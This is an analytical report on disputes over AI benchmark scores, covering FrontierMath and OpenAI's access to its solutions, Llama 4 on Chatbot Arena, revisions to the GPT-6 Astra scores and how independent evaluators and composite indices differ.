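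The last row assumes that Epoch AI's 290 problems include all 180 of OpenAI's. If a gap of 21 points can arise without any known change of model, differences in compute and the harness could also account for most of the o3 gap. News coverage in April 2025 focused on the difference between model versions. The versions certainly differed, but this may have had only a small effect on the FrontierMath score.

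### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, or about 57% for a 50-point lead.

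Meta's announcement, as quoted in a comment on thezvi's Substack, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The downloadable model was a different version. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the paired replies with users' votes, and according to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

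LMArena then tested the downloadable version of Maverick. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AINews. Because both versions went through the same voting system, the difference in rank is good evidence that the models themselves differ. No such comparison was possible for o3 on FrontierMath.

Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, so Meta had not clearly broken a rule. LMArena changed its policy afterwards. The case is also weak evidence about Meta's other scores, since Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond result for Maverick was within three points of Meta's own.

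### Choosing the best of many private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the three months before the release, and another 16 on its image leaderboard. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard over the same period. A company could release the version with the best private score and leave the others unpublished. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

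This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that a company tests N identical models and that each score has a standard error of s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average exceed the true one by:

- 0.56s for 2 models
- 1.5s for 10 models
- 2.0s for 27 models
- 2.2s for 50 models

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other developers' models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

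LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise.

LMArena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that these gains depend on the spread chosen for the simulated scores. The simulated gains also include real differences between models, and helping a company find its best model is a legitimate use of a leaderboard. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

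The formula above gives a gain of 11 points for 50 models if each score has a standard error of about five points. The identical Cohere models had standard errors of about 11 points, which would give a gain of about 21 points for 27 models. Luck alone would therefore realistically add 10 to 20 points, which is enough to pass several models on a crowded leaderboard but equivalent to winning only 51–53% of votes. The gain shrinks as new votes arrive after release. Maverick's case involved more than luck, because Meta had tuned the winning version for conversation.

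LMArena said that any developer could test several versions. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address the unpublished scores, which would have shown how many attempts a company needed to produce a good model.

Choosing which result to publish can inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks too. In Miller's worked example for GPQA Diamond, run-to-run variation has a standard error of 2.9 points. With that much variation, a developer that ran the test five times and published only the best result would overstate its model's score by 3.4 points on average. The typical gap between developers' scores and Epoch AI's is smaller than that.

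### High-compute products and footnotes

Since 2025, companies have sold some of their high-compute settings as separate products. OpenAI describes o3-pro as a version of o3 that thinks for longer. Google sells Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Epoch AI tested on FrontierMath in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Outsiders can check a score for such a product, though it may still not apply to the standard model with a similar name.

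Announcements also include more detail about test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 17 footnotes and a general notice that each score is the highest the model reached at any reasoning effort. This rule probably explains why the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in the draft to 99.9%, since Astra did slightly better at high effort than at maximum effort with the provider harness. The rule can also let luck raise the reported scores somewhat, since a model tested at several effort levels has several chances to score high.

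Some scores still come from a model that ordinary customers cannot use. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test with Astra's production safeguards switched off. The result is useful for judging how dangerous the model could be. The launched version refuses to write even proof-of-concept attacks, so customers could not use it for the same tasks.

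The comparisons with competitors also have caveats. On ExploitGym, a similar test, the score listed for Claude Fable comes from Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI tested its models there without the usual six-hour limit, although it says this made little difference. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused questions on the medical test HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5 instead.

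### Scores that OpenAI changed after the launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published the Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, then withdrew and republished it. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies and found changes on five benchmarks. The last column shows the announcement's scores as of 5 September.

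| Benchmark | Model | First copy | Later on 3 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
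| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) to 78% (32 problems). It was 83% (34 problems) when Forlini wrote on 4 September, and later returned to 87.8%. By 10 September, OpenAI had also raised the older Claude Fable 5's score by one problem, from 87.8% to 90.2%.

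OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. This explanation could account for most of the changes, but it doesn't identify the reason for each one. A change of four FrontierMath problems could come from a new run or a different source, since OpenAI usually takes competitors' scores from published leaderboards.

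Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suggested that companies are rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores, which help their marketing. They also criticised the technical document accompanying Astra for omitting the number of questions in the hallucination test. A drop from 4.2% to 2% could easily be due to chance on a test with 200 questions, but not on one with 2,000.

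OpenAI was more specific about ExploitBench but gave two different explanations. It told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A footnote in the announcement instead attributes the lower score of 5.5% to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score but only about 3.4 times the higher one.

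TNW wrote that the changes mostly favoured Astra. This was true of the temporary hallucination and FrontierMath scores, but OpenAI had reversed both by 5 September. Of the two changes that remained, one raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and the other raised two Anthropic models' scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points. The lasting effect therefore slightly favoured Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to inflate Astra's lead. Still, readers who saw the announcement on its first evening got a comparison more flattering to Astra, with no notice that the numbers had changed.

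Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift just before a launch because the model version and test settings are still changing. He proposed that companies explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Epoch AI already records these changes for FrontierMath.

### Whether the scores were deceptive

The news report on o3 concluded that the lower independent result did not mean OpenAI had lied. Mark Chen mentioned the computing settings, the company also published a lower score, and nobody has shown that the 25% was false. But his comparison was weak because it set o3's high-compute result against scores below 2% for other companies' models, although the lower o3 score was probably the closer match in test conditions. He also did not say how much computing "aggressive" meant, so nobody outside OpenAI could estimate what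 the result would cost or whether a customer could obtain it.

Specialists misread the result too. After the announcement, Glazer expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay on FrontierMath describes similar alarm, but reports that the public version of o3-mini later could not solve a single recent Olympiad problem, despite its reported 32% on FrontierMath. The essay says this is mainly because FrontierMath problems need a short final answer instead of a proof. Better disclosure of the test settings would have corrected only part of the misunderstanding.

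The charge is stronger against Meta. It promoted a model using the score of an experimental version that behaved differently and ranked higher, although its announcement did mention the experimental version. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its results, while Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" them.

In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Epoch AI's reviewer called some of xAI's launch charts misleading, partly because they included results with a Python tool for two contests that people take by hand. But the reviewer said these faults did not undermine the overall conclusions about the model.

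The defence that OpenAI disclosed the conditions is much stronger for Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 than it was for o3. The footnote identifies the harness, any developer can use the same features, and ARC Prize obtained the score in its own tests. TNW, which criticised how people had used the number, concluded that OpenAI was not hiding anything. The o3 announcement also disclosed that the conditions were unusual, but without the model, the harness or the amount of computing, nobody outside OpenAI could check the result.

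## FrontierMath: OpenAI's funding, its access to the problems, and the held-out set

When OpenAI reported o3's FrontierMath score in December 2024, it had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. No other developer had this advantage. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI soon admitted that it should have disclosed more. It is much harder to establish whether the access raised the scores of OpenAI's models.

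### The terms of the agreement

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) sets out the terms of OpenAI's involvement. After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, Epoch AI approached several potential funders, and OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which became Tiers 1–3. OpenAI owns all of them and has every statement and solution except the solutions to a held-out set.

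Epoch AI can test any company's models on these problems and publish the results. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else, so another developer could get the same access only if OpenAI, a competitor, agreed.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of them did not know, and that it should have informed them more systematically.

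### Disclosure and complaints

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch AI revised its paper and added a footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the revision was the paper's fifth version. Epoch AI still did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

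The details came out the following month, after a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, the mathematicians had not learned of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. The Decoder reported that they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that the contributors "deserved to know who might have access to their work". He said Epoch AI should have made openness with them a condition of the deal. He also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems or solutions to train its models.

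One contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept to the agreement, and other participants wanted the agreement in writing. OpenAI publicly denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Besiroglu's reply also made the safeguards sound stronger than they were. He wrote that a held-out set, "unseen" by OpenAI, allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. But Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer said at about the same time that the organization was still developing the set and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had used the set. Glazer personally believed the score was accurate. The formal clarification confirmed that the 50-problem set was unfinished and said OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

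### What OpenAI has

The most precise account of OpenAI's access comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It covers the private problems in the first version of the benchmark, before the corrections of June 2026:

| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
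| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

Tier 4 is better protected because Epoch AI withholds the statements of the 20 held-out problems as well as their solutions. OpenAI has the statements of the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so its staff or models could try to work out the answers.

Even the held-out problems in Tier 4 were not fully hidden from OpenAI. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the problem statements, but not the reference solutions, passed through OpenAI's servers.

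The held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 are probably not a random sample. systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* puts the benchmark at 180 problems on 26 November 2024, 197 on 4 December and 300 on 28 February 2025. OpenAI used the 180-problem version for its o3 score. Epoch AI could not take back solutions that OpenAI already had, so it presumably chose the held-out problems mostly from those that mathematicians finished later. If the later problems were harder or easier than the early ones, a model would score differently on the held-out problems than on the rest, even without any unfair advantage.

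### How access could raise a score

The most obvious way for a developer to gain an advantage is to train a model on the solutions, since the model could then memorise the answers. The verbal agreement prohibited this. According to systems-analysis.ru, a developer can also use private problems to improve its prompts, investigate errors or tune its test software without training on them.

A developer could, for example, use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which can inflate the chosen version's score, as on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI denied doing this for o1 and o3, but the agreement Besiroglu described mentioned only training.

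A developer could also study the problem statements to learn which topics and question types the benchmark contains, then write similar problems for training. This would help its models on the held-out problems too, so comparing scores on the accessible and held-out problems would not reveal it. The held-out set can only detect advantages specific to the problems OpenAI has.

### Comparing the accessible and held-out problems

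The held-out test compares a model's solve rates on the accessible and held-out problems. If the two groups are equally difficult, a model that has benefited from the solutions should do better on the accessible ones.

Epoch AI reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%), for a total of 15 out of 48. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting".

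Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, shows how unusual this split is. Suppose that the 15 solved problems were scattered at random among the 48. The probability that exactly k of them would be in the held-out set is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(28, 15 − k) / C(48, 15)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On average, about 6.3 of the 15 would be in the held-out set. The probability of ten or more is 2.0%. Adding the equally unlikely splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.027.

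The same calculation is possible for two other OpenAI models. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in at least one of its two runs, and that five of the eight were held out. For GPT-5.4 Pro, it published percentages, which correspond to the counts below.

| Model and tiers | Accessible problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
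| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.23 |

All three Tier 4 results are the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. But they are not independent of one another, because the models tend to solve the same problems. For instance, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved.

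In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. An unfair advantage would produce a gap in this direction, but chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about 11% of the time. Epoch AI described neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences as statistically significant, and neither is significant in exact tests.

### How large an advantage the test could detect

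A result that is not significant is reassuring only if the test could have found a problem. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(p(1 − p)(1/237 + 1/53))

where p is the model's overall score as a fraction. At a score of 50%, this is 7.6 percentage points. A difference has to reach about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of finding a real advantage, the advantage would have to be about 21 points.

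A 15-point advantage would therefore go undetected about half the time. Such an advantage on 237 of the 290 problems would add about 12 points to the model's total score. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −4 to 25 points, so the result is consistent with either no advantage or a large one.

The test is somewhat more sensitive for low-scoring models. At an overall score of 10%, about what the released o3 achieved, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of roughly 13 points. On Tier 4, which has only 20 held-out problems, the advantage would have to be about 40 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it in a model that scores near 50%.

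A larger held-out set would help only modestly. If Epoch AI had divided the 290 problems evenly, the smallest advantage the test could reliably detect would have fallen from 21 points to about 16. Detecting a ten-point advantage would take nearly 400 problems in each group, more than the whole benchmark contains.

### Unequal difficulty and the missing comparison

These calculations assume that the accessible and held-out problems are equally difficult, but the Tier 4 results suggest that they are not. Access to solutions should not make a model worse at those problems, so a 30-point higher score on the held-out set probably means that its problems were easier, although chance may explain part of the gap.

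A difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems could hide a real advantage from access. If GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved only two of the 28 accessible problems without that access, and access allowed it to solve three more, the published result would still be 5 of 28 against 10 of 20 held-out problems. Epoch AI correctly states that it found no evidence of over-fitting, but the comparison can't rule it out.

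Models from companies that never had the solutions would provide the right control. If the accessible problems are simply harder, Google's and Anthropic's models should also do worse on them. The advantage from access is then

(a − h) − (a′ − h′)

where a and h are the OpenAI model's scores on the accessible and held-out problems, and a′ and h′ are the other model's. GPT-5.4 Pro's difference on Tier 4 was −30 points. If a Google model of similar strength also had a difference of −30 points, the estimated advantage would be zero. If the Google model's difference was −45 points, OpenAI's estimated advantage would be 15 points. The two models need similar total scores, because a model that solves almost nothing or almost everything has little room for a gap.

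Epoch AI reports only total scores for other companies' models, without separating held-out problems from the rest. Its post on GPT-5 Pro splits that model's score but not those of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, and its scores for Gemini 3 Pro are not split either. Google's AI co-mathematician, which solved 48% of Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it, would be a good match for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI should have the results needed for this comparison and would only have to publish four numbers per model.

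A developer can lead the benchmark without access to the solutions. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI ran both models with its standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. Access was therefore probably not decisive by then, but it could still have raised GPT-5.5's score.

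### The audit of June 2026

Both OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores on the first version relied on the same problems and answers, many of which turned out to be faulty. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a corrected version:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
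| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Some were missing assumptions or mistakes in the grading program rather than wrong answers.

OpenAI's access seems to have helped reveal the errors. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing models. Epoch AI then did its own audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians reviewed.

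Reviewers had already found faults when they rechecked 35 problems for the original paper: two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess, according to systems-analysis.ru. The wrong answers alone affected about 6% of the problems. If the ten faults were in ten different problems, 29% were faulty, which is much closer to what the audit later found.

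Epoch AI reported that the corrections raised all models' scores and left the rankings similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) collected two systems' Tier 4 scores from before and after the audit. The last column below shows the highest score the corrections alone could have produced, if the system had failed all seven removed problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones.

| System | First version | Second version | Highest score from corrections alone |
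|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% | 70.7% (29 of 41) |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's 37-point rise to the corrections. The corrections could account for at most 35 points, and only if the errors had denied the model credit on all 19 faulty problems. Some of the rise probably comes from differences between the runs. The audit may have changed GPT-5.5's score by more than the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3.

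Comparing a developer's score with an independent one could not have revealed these faults. If the reference answer is wrong, both evaluators reject a correct answer, so their scores can agree closely and both be far too low.

The audit may have missed some errors. A model can most easily flag a faulty problem when its answer differs from the reference solution. If the model's answer contains the same mistake as the reference solution, the two match, so the error is easy to miss and the model keeps a point it didn't earn. The audit was therefore better suited to finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

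The faulty problems also complicate the held-out comparison. If most of Tier 4's 19 faulty problems were in the set OpenAI had, they could explain much of GPT-5.2 Pro's poor result on that set. Epoch AI could repeat the comparison on the corrected problems.

The old errors could provide a better test for memorisation. A model trained on OpenAI's copy of the solutions might repeat wrong reference answers that a model solving the problems correctly would not give. A model can also make the same mistake as a problem's author independently, so the evaluator would need to check whether models match wrong reference answers more often on the problems OpenAI can access than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI could do this with the answers it has stored from earlier runs.

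### Scores on the corrected benchmark

Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's first results on the corrected benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In July, OpenAI reported 89% and 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to systems-analysis.ru. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, according to 量子位.

Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated. Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, though it did not solve every problem in a single run. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

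Astra's score also limits how much OpenAI's access could matter on Tier 4 today. The score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI did not have all 41 under the terms Epoch AI described in its GPT-5.4 post, so Epoch AI probably ran the test or supplied the missing problems. Even if all seven removed problems came from the held-out set, 13 of the 41 would still be held out. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13, or 92%. This assumes that the score comes from a single run and that Epoch AI continued to withhold the same problems.

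### What the dispute says about disclosure and about the scores

Epoch AI admitted that it had not properly disclosed OpenAI's involvement. Mathematicians agreed to write problems without knowing that an AI company would own them, and some might have refused had they known. Readers who saw o3's score of over 25% in December 2024 could not take into account OpenAI's access to the test's solutions, which was not in the paper's one-line acknowledgement.

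The evidence that access raised OpenAI's scores is weak. Epoch AI's later score of about 10% for the released o3 is evidence against memorisation. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Epoch AI's test. Even if all 29 of o3's correct answers were on those 237, the model solved only 12% of them. A model that had memorised a large share of the solutions should have done much better.

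The o3-mini result is also evidence against memorisation. Epoch AI measured 11% for the model, while OpenAI had reported over 32%, and a model that had memorised the answers should not need a larger reasoning budget to produce them. This argument is less conclusive for o3, because the version OpenAI tested in December was a different model. It also does not rule out subtler benefits from access to the problems, such as using them to choose between versions of a model.

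Rute (2025), an AI researcher who disclosed conflicts of interest, argued in an online chat for users of the proof checker Lean that people were assuming the affair was much worse than it was. AI companies can easily get the answers to public tests such as MATH and AIME, and researchers have loosely trusted them not to train directly on those answers. He saw no reason to treat FrontierMath differently, though he wondered whether its team would ever fully recover.

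The comparison with public tests is reasonable as far as OpenAI's honesty is concerned, but OpenAI was the only developer that could see FrontierMath's answers, whereas every developer can see a public test's. Researchers also valued FrontierMath because its problems were private, so secret access damaged its credibility more than it would have damaged a public test's. If the access had been disclosed at the launch, readers could have taken it into account when judging the o3 score.

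### Epoch AI's practice since 2025

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its posts on GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave the number of Tier 4 problems OpenAI had. The pages for the corrected benchmark are less specific. They mention OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to "a subset" of the problems, and link to a conflict-of-interest statement.

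Epoch AI chose a different arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematical questions that it launched in January 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work, and Epoch AI is the sole owner. Nobody knew the answers when Epoch AI chose the questions, so there are no solutions to keep secret. A program called a verifier checks whether a proposed solution is correct.

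Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers and uses the money to expand the collection. Any company can buy access, but so far only OpenAI has. A developer can gain an advantage by using a verifier to check thousands of attempts automatically, even though the verifier does not contain the answer. Epoch AI names the buyer on the benchmark's main page, which it did not do for FrontierMath in November 2024.

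The same page has a dated list of changes. In July 2026, for example, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people had solved with essential help from AI, including several it had previously credited to humans. It recommends counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories, so the number of problems "solved by AI" can change without any new solution.

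In September 2026, Epoch AI went further and introduced a test whose problems and code are all public, so no developer has privileged access. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test, a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof in Lean, which checks it automatically, and gets one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300.

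GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five problems in total. All of Astra's attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for its benchmark run. Epoch AI published both results but said that only the 3% was a benchmark score.

Solutions to public problems will eventually appear in the data that companies use to train models. Epoch AI therefore plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data cutoff and compare models on the rest.

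## Why independent evaluators disagree with each other

Epoch AI treated only one of its two GPT-6 Astra results on the Erdős problems as a benchmark score. Evaluators sometimes make similar decisions differently, so a model can have several independent scores on one test.

### One model on one test

Vals AI published two GPQA Diamond scores for Claude Fable 5, 93.18% (second on its leaderboard) and 55.56% (94th). *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains the difference. Anthropic's classifiers screened prompts before they reached Fable 5 and blocked any they flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the building of AI models. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal for each blocked prompt unless they had turned on a fallback that sent it to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

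The higher score includes Opus 4.8's answers, and the lower one counts refusals as failures. The two scores differ by about 75 of the 198 questions (38%), so the classifiers must have blocked at least that many. On the Vals Index, which combines several tests, the choice between these scoring methods changed the score by only 0.22 points.

The first score applies to customers who use the fallback and the second to customers who don't, so neither is an error. But neither measures how well Fable 5 itself would have answered the blocked questions.

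Other evaluators handled the refusals in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, which were used on about 8% of the tasks in its index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53% with the fallback. If refusals had counted as wrong, the score would have been between 44% and 53%. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone (22.8%) and for all tasks (22.0%).

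CAISI's and Vals AI's GPQA Diamond scores for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 differ by about six points, and the cause is harder to find. CAISI had checked its setup against Z.ai's own score. If the errors in the two evaluators' scores were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 7% of the time, and the true figure is lower because both used the same questions. A difference in settings or in the company hosting the model is therefore a more likely explanation than chance, but the published scores do not show what the difference was.

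A single evaluator can also get different scores for the same model by using different harnesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, in its general index, GPT-6 Astra solved 59% of the 66 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model solved 56% when run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The difference is about two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's own score for Astra at launch was 57.7%, between the two. The scores for Claude Fable 5.1 differed more. It scored 55.8% in the launch comparison that the software company Vellum reproduced, but 52.0% when Artificial Analysis tested it. Astra's lead was therefore larger in the independent evaluation, at about seven points, than in the launch comparison, at about two.

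Evaluators can also agree closely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77% on SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark's maintainers measured 76.8%. Each used one simple harness for all models.

### The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average

Composite indices add another source of disagreement, because each evaluator chooses which tests to combine and how. Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as

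index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the model's score on one test and each w is that test's weight. The weights add up to 100%. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four categories that count equally:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
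| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index includes two scores from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy makes up 10% of it, and avoiding hallucinations (false answers that the model presents as fact) makes up 5%.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which comes from comparisons between pairs of models and has no fixed maximum, so Artificial Analysis has to convert it before adding it to the index. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is fixed at 1,000, gets 25%. A gain of 100 Elo points raises the test score by 5 points and the index by 0.75 points.

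### The Epoch Capabilities Index is an estimate of ability

Epoch AI does not set weights. It uses item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as ability increases.

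Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using the scores of 264 models on 59 benchmarks. It can compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models' results link those benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing, because scores near either end of the scale give little information about ability.

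Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It publishes a 90% credible interval for every other model, which contains the model's ability with 90% probability if the method's assumptions hold. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete.

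The two indices also treat test settings differently. Artificial Analysis scores a model separately at each reasoning effort. Epoch AI takes the model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning efforts and hosting companies, so a model tested at many settings has more chances of scoring high by luck.

Epoch AI's method assumes that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, as stated in the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If one model is better at mathematics and another at software, their order on the index depends on which benchmarks are in the data and how informative they are.

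### How the two methods can reverse a ranking

To see how the methods differ, suppose two models both take two tests with a difficulty of 145.4. Test 1 has a slope of 0.08 and test 2 a slope of 0.21, the values Epoch AI gives for the real benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Simple average | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
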